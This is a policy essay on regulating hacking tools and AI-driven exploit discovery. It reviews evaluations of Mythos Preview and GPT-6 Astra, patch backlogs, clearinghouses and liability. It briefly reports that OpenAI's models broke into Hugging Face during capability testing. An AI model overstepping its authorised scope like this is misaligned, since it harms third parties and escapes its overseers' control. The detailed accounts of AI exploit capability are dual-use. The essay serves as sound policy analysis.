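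One country can't license a global trade, so Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in 2024 to get governments to agree on rules for commercial hacking tools. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) was its first product. The code is voluntary and non-binding, and 27 countries have signed it. The process produced guidelines for companies on 11 November 2026. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reported that 14 of the 43 countries at the conference endorsed them, including the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan.

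Under the guidelines, companies should vet customers, build in safeguards against misuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk, but they face no penalty if they don't. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reports that campaigners had wanted more, including a compulsory switch for disabling a tool after sale. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Starks that nobody has a clear way to track what countries are doing to carry out either document.

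The larger weakness is that relevant countries and companies have stayed away. Israel and India, where important vendors operate, were still not taking part in July 2026, and neither was Spain, according to Tech Policy Press. The Record found that the firms at the 2025 conference weren't the ones whose products had caused concern. Some participants have also complained that Britain and France want to restrict other countries' access while promoting their own industries.

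Still, the signatories include some of the largest customers, who don't need a treaty to refuse to buy. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre wants binding conditions on government purchases. That seems more promising than anything in the guidelines, because a vendor that ignores a code of conduct will probably still care about losing a contract.

### Outbidding the market, and bug bounties

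In a 2014 conference speech, Dan Geer, then the chief information security officer of In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that invests for the CIA, proposed that the United States offer ten times any competing bid for a vulnerability and publish everything it bought. Vendors could then fix the flaws, and exploits stockpiled by rival states would stop working. Geer expected some sellers to refuse American money, but thought that as tools made flaws easier to find, others would find the same flaws and sell them to the United States. Holdouts would therefore have to sell quickly or end up with nothing.

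The plan would cost less than it might seem. If each of the 90 zero-days in Google's count for 2025 had a competing bid of $2 million, as in Williams's largest contract, the government would pay $1.8 billion at Geer's rate, less than a fifth of the White House's estimate of the damage from NotPetya. But the offer would attract more sellers. People would arrange fake rival bids, and programmers might plant flaws in their employers' products to sell later. Publishing a flaw also turns it into an N-day, which would leave the hospital with the overworked technician worse off for a while.

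Geer also saw that the plan makes sense only if vulnerabilities are sparse, so that each purchase noticeably reduces the number left. The thousands of flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found suggest they are dense in a lot of software, though Linus Torvalds's impression that the surge has peaked suggests the opposite, at least for Linux. Either way, AI companies now find flaws in bulk and report them without paying a seller, so a government that liked Geer's idea could get much of the benefit by funding repairs.

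Bug bounties are a modest version of the same plan, in which vendors pay for flaws in their own products. They give researchers a legal sale with quick payment and no obligation to maintain anything. But the vendor caps the payment, usually well below what a broker offers. Apple tried to compete by raising its top award to $2 million in October 2025. By August 2026 it had announced a pause in the programme, which d'Antoine connects to the difficulty of knowing which of the many AI-found flaws matter. cURL and the Internet Bug Bounty have also stopped paying for reports, so some researchers have fewer lawful buyers than a year ago, even though flaws have become much easier to find.

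### Cheap discovery and expensive targets

A test by the security company Xint gives some idea of how fast the cost of finding flaws is falling. Xint asked publicly available AI models to find a critical flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the models could not find the flaw in May 2026, but found it for $43 in July and about $4 in September, when one model needed 13 minutes. An attempt with an earlier model had taken 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. Xint sells this kind of search, and it picked a flaw that somebody had already found, so the $4 leaves out the money a real attacker would waste looking in the wrong places. Even so, the flaw was in one of the most closely examined programs in the world.

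The gap between finding a flaw and having an exploit chain to sell is shrinking as well. In October, The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) described how the company XBOW took six days to combine three Chrome flaws into an exploit that ran code on a Windows computer. The article values the chain at $250,000, which matches the top reward Google set for Chrome flaws in 2024. Crowdfense's price list that year went up to $3 million for Chrome. XBOW's researchers are specialists, and most people with the same model couldn't have done this. But if even twenty teams can produce such a chain in a week, it's hard to see who would keep paying millions for one.

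People in the exploit trade disagree about how AI will change it. d'Antoine thinks that an exploit for software that AI models search heavily is already a "half-day". The exploit still works because the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw yet, but the buyer should expect it to stop working soon and should suspect that rivals have it too. She believes the days of a lone hacker making a fortune from one perfect exploit are probably over, partly because many of the best people now work for Anthropic and OpenAI. AISLE argues that AI has made easy flaws cheaper and the hardest ones more valuable, and points to top prices that kept rising after 2016. But those prices mostly predate the models in question, as do Williams's contracts, the last of which was signed in June 2025. Whatever governments have paid since the spring of 2026 is secret.

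Both could be right. Suppose an exploit is worth $100,000 a month to an agency, and there is a 5% chance each month that someone repairs the flaw. The exploit will last about 20 months on average and is worth roughly $2 million. If AI searches raise the monthly risk to 20%, it will last five months and is worth $500,000. An exploit for a target in which the models can't find flaws will last as long as before, and its price will rise if the agency has lost its other ways in. Buyers of short-lived exploits will probably want subscriptions, with the seller replacing each exploit when it stops working. The instalments and support payments in Williams's contracts were a step in that direction.

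Sales controls are nearly pointless for software like the hospital program, because a thief who can find the missing check for a few dollars has no reason to go to a broker, and no licensing office will learn of the flaw. For up-to-date phones and browsers, a market is likely to remain for some time, with few capable sellers and with buyers who are mostly governments or firms that supply them. A licensing office might be able to oversee a few dozen such deals a year, if the governments that buy the exploits want it to.

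## The case for controlling the capability to find exploits

Rules about individual exploits apply only to flaws that somebody already knows about. If these rules worked as intended, agencies would disclose whatever the review board told them to, and brokers would sell only to customers approved by a licensing office. The number of exploits in dangerous hands would fall at first, but after that it would depend on how quickly people found new ones, which is determined by their ability to find flaws. People who favour capability controls think governments should worry more about new flaws than about those already known.

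Making an agency give up exploits constrains it less when it can replace them quickly. Suppose an agency holds 50 exploits that last 20 months on average, so it has to replace two or three a month. If a review board makes it give up ten, it needs about four months to replace them at that rate. With an AI model that produces ten a week, it would need only a week. IAPS thinks a state with enough computing power might not need a stockpile, because it could search a target's software whenever it wanted a way in. A board that meets once a month could then be reviewing flaws that the agency had finished using.

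A rule that required a decision about every flaw would overwhelm its reviewers even faster than AI findings would overwhelm the American board. The developers of the Linux kernel, the operating system's core, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. At ten minutes each, a thousand flaws would take a board about 167 hours, or a month of full working days, for one piece of software. A rule about AI models would cover a much shorter list.

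The companies on that list are easier to find than the people who sell exploits. A broker can move to the Emirates, and anyone with a laptop can look for flaws. Training one of the strongest models takes enormous computing power, which few companies have, and using it well takes more. IAPS notes that when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave models ten times as much computing power per attempt, their performance on simulated attacks improved by up to 59%. This is partly why IAPS wants the United States to keep its export controls on computing.

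Advocates can argue for a temporary restriction. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, and Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained why in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They compared AI models to fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they now help defenders more. Anthropic's researchers expect the same of AI models in the long run, but worry that attackers could benefit more in the meantime if companies release models carelessly. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Mythos Preview had found, so an immediate release would have given everyone the same search tool while nearly all of those flaws were still open.

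*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's NCSC that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If that's right, a few months' delay helps defenders more than it hurts them, even though rivals will catch up. AISI has found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now trail the leading models by less than the six to ten months they did in 2025.

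### What Anthropic reported in April 2026

A month before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. That was reassuring until the April assessment, because a model with that balance of skills mostly helps defenders.

Its best-known test used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs the code in web pages. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed all of them. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway on 29 more.

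The exploits ran against a laboratory copy of the browser component that lacked Firefox's outer defences, including the sandbox, which confines a web page's code. None of the 181 would have taken over an ordinary user's computer by itself. Carlini and colleagues also gave only a rough number of attempts, so readers can't calculate an exact success rate. But both models faced the same test, and neither problem can explain a jump from two successes to 181.

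In a second, broader test, the researchers ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data, across about a thousand open-source projects. They graded each run's worst crash on a five-step scale, from a simple crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached the third step once and never got higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the two lowest steps and a handful on the third and fourth, and it took complete control of ten fully patched programs.

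Ten out of 7,000 is a low rate, and a human expert might not find it impressive. It matters because a run is cheap and needs no expert. Carlini and colleagues gave the costs of a few whole campaigns:

- A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. They turned up a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash a machine, and several dozen other findings.
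- Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, which a great many video services use, cost about $10,000. One of the flaws was 16 years old, and years of automated testing had missed it.
- One exploit that used already published flaws to gain full control of a Linux machine took under a day and cost under $2,000.

The single run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but that figure, like Xint's $4, leaves out the cost of the searches that found nothing.

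The assessment also describes Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely, and found a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is an anecdote, and the researchers didn't count how often the model failed. The case for leaving tools unregulated, though, has always relied partly on how few people can use them. If the anecdote is typical, a criminal who wants to attack a hospital no longer needs to hire one of those people.

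Outsiders could check little of this in April because almost all the flaws were still secret. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports so that it could later prove it had held them. It also hired security contractors to check the findings by hand, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. This agreement makes the claim of thousands of serious flaws believable, although Anthropic chose the contractors.

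### Exploit-building tests

Academics published two harder tests in the following weeks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Mythos Preview's results on both. Each test gives a model a known, patched flaw and measures how far the model gets towards an attack.

ExploitBench uses 41 old flaws in V8, the Chrome component that Xint tested. With Chrome's internal sandbox for V8 switched on, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 21 of the 41. No other model did this on any flaw with the standard setup, and one model did it on two with a proprietary harness (the software that gives a model its tools and memory). Anthropic staff ran the Claude models, but the academics who built the test verified the transcripts.

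ExploitGym is larger, with 898 flaws and a two-hour limit for each. Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 of them, against 15 for Opus 4.6. The abstract of the *ExploitGym* paper reports 120 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so Anthropic's lead over its main competitor was much smaller than its lead over its own previous model. Most of these runs had common defences turned off, but the models still exploited some flaws with them on.

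Cheng and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on twelve recent thefts from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. It reproduced all twelve in simulation and took $35 million in pretend money. They expected equally capable models to be widely available within six to twelve months, or between November 2026 and May 2027.

### The British tests

AISI's results carry more weight than Anthropic's own, because Anthropic has a commercial interest in its model seeming remarkable. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could solve any puzzles at that level. AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about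 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" imitates the control systems of an industrial plant, and "Zero Energy" is a newer, better-defended company network.

| Results published | Model | Range | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
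| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The first two ranges were easy in some ways because the models started inside the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI said only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had a way in, a description that fits many hospitals.

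To measure the speed of progress, AISI estimated in May how long a human expert would need for each task in a set, then worked out the longest tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February estimate that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in an estimate the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend, but AISI couldn't tell whether a new trend had begun because the set contains only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. At either pace, a law that named a particular level of skill could be out of date by the time it took effect.

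AISI built Zero Energy, a cyber range meant to be hard, over five months with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike in The Last Ones, nobody deliberately planted a route in. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so members of the public could not simply have repeated it.

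Real products are harder to attack than cyber ranges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes a test run with OpenAI on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found new zero-days, including one in a widely used database that would let an attacker on the same network run commands on the server. But it solved none of the challenges in the hardest group and never broke into a fully hardened target.

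That makes it hard to say whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can, without human help, build working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support that rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Irregular's results would support it only if "hardened" means something less than "fully hardened". A government that wanted to regulate models above some threshold would face the same dispute over which models had crossed it.

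OpenAI's late-2026 models, at least, are much more capable than the model that started the debate. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 equals or exceeds Mythos 5 on its internal cyber tests, and Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview. AISI has not yet published a Zero Energy result for an Anthropic model.

### The sceptics

The most careful sceptical review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), separates building exploits from finding flaws. Epoch AI, the research group that published it, measures AI progress. It combined about fifteen tests of exploit building into one index, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Claims that the two models were equal often relied on scores from an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests so easy that both models scored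 close to the maximum.

Epoch AI is much less sure about the ability to find flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and a lot of searching with an older model might have found many of the same ones. AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. AISLE also sells a competing product.

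The cURL project is better evidence, because its volunteers had already run several AI scanners over their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and reported four others that weren't real. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools had. But cURL is one of the most closely inspected programs in the world, and most software, including the hospitals' software, has been inspected far less.

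Epoch AI still concluded that Mythos' cyber abilities were more than hype, and that making them widely available would force people to patch much faster. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and had made an alarmed video about the model, was less sure. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50/50.

Epoch AI's distinction between finding flaws and building exploits makes a restriction on building exploits easier to defend than one on looking for flaws. If older models that anyone can use already find flaws well, restricting the newest one won't do much to slow the flow of discoveries. It could still slow the flow of working exploits, where the jump in capability was clearest. The advocates' argument about stock and flow therefore works better for exploits than for vulnerabilities.

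Sceptics can also cite Martin, who reported in September and again in November that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the surge in patches. Advocates can answer that the restrictions worked, or that attackers are slow to change their habits. Nobody can check, because we can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in 2026. The closest comparison is the launch of GPT-5.5, which didn't cause a disaster. Attackers may also need exploits less than people in this debate assume. When models from four AI companies got into real systems during security tests last summer, most of them used basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords.

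### An ability that nobody can remove

The main objection to capability controls comes from Anthropic's own account, in which Carlini and colleagues wrote that they "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to exploit software. They said the skill followed from general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. If so, a company can't remove the hacking skill without weakening the programming skill, and every developer that builds a better programming assistant will also make it better at hacking. To prevent the capability, a government would have to restrict general-purpose AI, including the assistant that the hospital program's maker would use to add its missing check.

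The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) questions this account. It accepts that the improvement was probably dramatic, but suggests that Anthropic deliberately taught hacking skills through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at a task. If so, a developer could omit that training, and a regulator could ask it to. This is an outsider's guess, and Anthropic knows what it trained. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* relays AISI's view that the gains aren't limited to one family of models, but that doesn't settle the matter, because they could have come from general progress or from two competitors training for the same skill. Even if the blog post is right, omitting the training would probably only delay the skill, because building exploits is largely a matter of writing and testing code.

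Advocates reasonably reply that developers and governments can restrict access to a model even when they can't restrict its abilities. Anthropic could not make a version of Mythos Preview that was good at programming and bad at break-ins, but it could limit the model to selected companies and open-source developers under a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a finer restriction, training the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, so two people can get different answers to the same question. In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to AI models without asking developers to remove any capabilities.

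This reply changes the purpose of the controls from keeping the capability out of the world to deciding who gets it first. Whoever runs them therefore has to tell defenders from attackers before the delay runs out. The delay may be short. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, a competitor on the trend would have caught up in about November.

The reply also covers only people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* examines the episode. Rules on release do not cover models that a laboratory uses internally. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training, but that pause was the company's own decision.

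## The case for repair and for punishing misuse

Holding back an AI model helps only if people use the extra time to fix their software. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that defenders could get ahead of attackers. By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. People who would leave both exploits and search tools unregulated see low patch rates like this as evidence that governments are working on the wrong problem.

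A software flaw is harmless once everybody has patched it, however many people know how to exploit it, but until then a single criminal who finds it can do damage. Stealing a hospital's X-ray images requires breaking into a server, which is already a crime. A government that concentrates on getting machines patched and punishing break-ins doesn't have to guess what someone will do with knowledge that has honest uses.

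Restrictions also hinder defenders. Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, points out that when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's models, safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its requests, so it had to use a Chinese open-weight model. Aspen Digital wants the US government to spend less effort on restricting models and more on getting them to the operators of power grids and hospitals. In the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, a former official of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, likewise criticises a proposal to vet models before release as "aimed at the wrong chokepoint".

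### What happened to the flaws Mythos Preview found

The best evidence for this position comes from Anthropic, which doesn't hold it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, as of 22 May, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, of which it rated 6,202 as severe (high or critical). Security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real, of which 1,094 were severe.

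Later accounts have muddled these figures. Aspen Digital reports 1,587 confirmed severe flaws, but that figure counts every flaw the model had rated severe that proved to be real, whatever its actual severity. Setting it beside the 23,019 also suggests that people had examined all the candidates and rejected most of them, when they hadn't yet looked at most of them. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) gives a third figure, 1,726, which counts all the confirmed flaws, including those the model had rated less than severe.

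*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May totals for reports and patches across all severities. The latest version (Anthropic, 2026) updates those totals to 2 November and includes findings from other Claude models.

| Stage | Severe findings, May | All findings, May | All findings, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
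| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (1,094 severe) | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

Many reports went to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers wanted them that way, so some of the reported flaws that remain unpatched are probably false alarms. In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low because most reports were still inside the 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people doing the work were overloaded. Several maintainers had told the company that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down.

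The first reason no longer holds, because every flaw reported by 22 May had passed its 90 days by the end of August. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, about 60% of them would still have been open in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company has since removed duplicate and withdrawn findings from its totals, so the true share may be lower. But between May and November, maintainers produced about three patches a day while Anthropic's reports grew by about 21 a day. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

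Outsiders have doubts about the data. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as severe, and the maintainers only 51.3%. He also found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while its dashboard showed 421. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells advice on which flaws to fix first, but the discrepancies are in Anthropic's own records. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, also found the low number of patches odd and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. If the maintainers' ratings are right, perhaps half of the supposedly severe backlog can wait. That would make the repair job smaller than it looks, but someone would still have to identify the flaws that can wait.

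Repairs go much faster when the owner of the code pays people to do them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's corporate customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference in speed largely to these companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

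Money would probably help. Besides the credits for its partners, Anthropic committed $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations when it launched the project. The credits can pay for writing patches as well as finding flaws, but they don't give volunteers an income. If a paid engineer needed three days to check, fix and test each of the 4,458 flaws that Anthropic had reported and maintainers had not patched by November, the work would take about 61 engineer-years and cost roughly $15 million at $250,000 a year. The three days are a guess, and engineers work slowly on unfamiliar code, but even ten times that cost would be a small fraction of the $10 billion of damage from NotPetya.

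Supporters of capability controls can reasonably use the same figures to defend the delay. The head start it provides and the money for repairs work better together. The case for repair is strongest when a government relies on the delay alone and doesn't fund repairs.

### What attackers learn from a patch

Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. A specialist used to need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured how much faster AI models do this.

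The Anthropic researchers gave the models 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages. The models got the changed source code but not the private bug reports. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the flaws, the first in about 12 minutes, and built working exploits for eight. The first exploit took under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. Mozilla's fixes appear in its public code a median of 19 days before the repaired browser ships, so an attacker with this model could have had an exploit more than two weeks before users could install the fix.

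Windows was a harder test, because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. Mythos Preview turned eight of 21 patched flaws in the core of the system into exploits that raised an ordinary account to full control, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those. Even Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled machines, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11.

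These exploits are only part of an attack. The Firefox tests left out the browser's other defences, and the Windows flaws are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine. An attacker would still have to find targets and avoid being noticed. The results also give some support to capability controls, since no other model Xiao and colleagues tested produced a full Windows exploit, even with safeguards off. But that protection lasts only while models like Mythos Preview stay restricted, and a patched machine is safe from these exploits whoever has the model.

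Most organisations are slow to install patches. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites a Verizon report which found that in 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% the year before. The median time to full repair rose from 32 days to 43. Aspen Digital cites an estimate that attackers act less than a day after disclosure. Such estimates are uncertain, but even if attackers took ten times as long, they would still have about a month before the median repair was complete.

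### Gold Eagle

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. Most of the argument about it concerned a voluntary scheme for testing AI models, but the order also gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle.

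Gold Eagle is supposed to collect reports of flaws that AI developers and companies have found. Software checks the reports and removes duplicates, and CERT/CC passes the important ones to vendors through its existing platform. The agencies are then meant to help get patches out and tell operators which ones matter most. Participation is voluntary, and researchers can still go straight to a vendor.

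Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards for handling vulnerability reports, thinks a well-run government clearinghouse could be valuable. But she told Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that CERT/CC doesn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size. Reports could then wait weeks or months, which would move the backlog from maintainers to the government. She also worries that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a very attractive target for hackers. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, which sells AI tools for securing code, sees no need for the government to step in. The Linux Foundation, IBM and the security firm Chainguard have all started similar projects.

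Companies have reasons to hesitate before reporting flaws. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a lawyer warned that a bank that reports its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a September alert from the law firm Wiley, said the law would lapse at the end of that month unless Congress renewed it.

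The clearinghouse also overlaps awkwardly with the equities process. The order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA in forming the clearinghouse, but it has no rule on whether the NSA may use a reported flaw before the vendor learns of it. The equities charter might cover such a case, but a voluntary scheme depends on the people reporting flaws believing that it will. The government would give up little by making a short public promise not to use reported flaws, at least compared with losing the reports.

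Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thinks the government is most useful when it tells people about a flaw and what to do about it. That helps a hospital with one overworked technician more than another database would.

### Deadlines for federal agencies

Governments can also order their own departments to patch faster. In May, federal agencies had an average of two to three weeks to fix critical flaws, and officials were considering a shorter deadline, according to Alger (2026), in *Security Experts Discuss Proposed Government Patching Deadlines*. In June, CISA (2026) issued a directive, BOD 26-04, that sets deadlines by risk. Officials ask four questions about each flaw:

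- Can people reach the affected machine from the internet?
- Are attackers already using the flaw?
- Can an attacker automate the whole exploit?
- Does the exploit give control of the system?

If the answer to all four is yes, the agency has three days to patch and must check whether somebody has already broken in. Other deadlines run up to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy, and the least urgent flaws can wait for the next system upgrade. The deadlines apply from 7 December 2026.

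The directive may relieve agencies as much as it burdens them. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws needed fixing in three days, and 60% could wait for an upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. In October, CISA gave agencies only days to fix flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites, after hackers began exploiting them. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the order when the extent of successful attacks was still unclear.

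CISA can't give orders to a private hospital. Its rules reach some companies that sell to the government, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, will require matching rules from the same date. Moussouris doubts that a single ranking could suit everyone, since at least two of the four answers depend on the organisation. For example, the missing check in the X-ray program is urgent for a hospital whose server can be reached from the internet, but much less urgent for one that keeps the server on a closed network.

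### Who should pay for bad software

The company that forgot the check in the X-ray program may lose some customers, but the hospitals and their patients bear most of the losses from a theft. Software licences commonly disclaim responsibility for such losses. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris argues that voluntary investment has clearly not been enough. She wants governments to consider liability laws for commercial vendors, to fund open-source maintainers, and to make companies that sell closed software spend a share of their profits on the open-source code they use.

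Liability would give vendors a reason to look for flaws before release, which is cheaper than asking ten thousand hospitals to patch afterwards. It also avoids the dual-use problem, because a court would judge the vendor's conduct and wouldn't need to decide whether a search tool was a weapon. The standard would be hard to set, because every large program has flaws and a vendor that had to pay for all of them would in effect be selling insurance. A more workable law would probably protect vendors that searched their code with good tools, shipped a patch within a fixed time and made it easy to install. It would have to exempt volunteers, or they would stop publishing their code, and leave the duty with the companies that build products on it. Courts would also have to divide the damages when a vendor had shipped a patch and the hospital hadn't installed it for six weeks.

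None of this would help quickly. Liability mostly improves software that people haven't written yet, while attackers in 2026 are exploiting code from 2015.

### Machines that nobody can patch

If the X-ray company goes bankrupt, there is nobody to sue and nobody with the source code to write a patch. With open-source software, a user can sometimes repair an old version, and Gold Eagle could tell others that the repair exists. Users of an abandoned closed product can only replace it or cut it off from the internet. A law could require vendors to announce how long they will support a product and to hand over the code when they stop, but it would come too late for products already abandoned.

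Even when a vendor ships a patch promptly, the operator of a power station or factory can't install it without stopping the plant, and has to test it first in case it breaks something. Xiao and colleagues expect industrial systems and medical devices to become more exposed as exploits get cheaper, because many of them get updates only at fixed times. Advocates of repair reply that operators have other defences that work even when a particular patch is missing. Operators can separate the control system from the office network, require a second proof of identity at login and keep good logs. Vendors can also rewrite critical components in programming languages that prevent whole classes of error.

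These replies are reasonable but incomplete. Isolation fails when a contractor plugs in a laptop, and rewriting a component takes years, after which the plant still has to install it. Where machines will stay vulnerable for a decade, slowing the spread of exploits is valuable, and a policy of repair alone does not do that.

### Punishing the break-in

The criminal-law part of Executive Order 14409 requires the attorney general to give priority to cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, under existing laws on computer intrusion, wire fraud and identity fraud. Prosecutors don't have to classify anyone's tools, and the law treats an intruder who uses an AI model the same way as one who uses a stolen password. These laws therefore also cover the many break-ins that need no exploit.

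But many of the most dangerous attackers are beyond the reach of prosecutors. Anthropic names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks, and none of them is likely to send its hackers to an American court. Peter Williams went to prison for selling Trenchant's exploits, while the owner of the Russian broker that bought them got sanctions. Advocates can reply that the other rules don't reach these attackers either. No Western licensing office can stop a Russian broker from selling to a Russian agency, but patching a server keeps out any intruder who relies on that flaw, wherever he lives. This is a good reply, though it supports repair much more than punishment.

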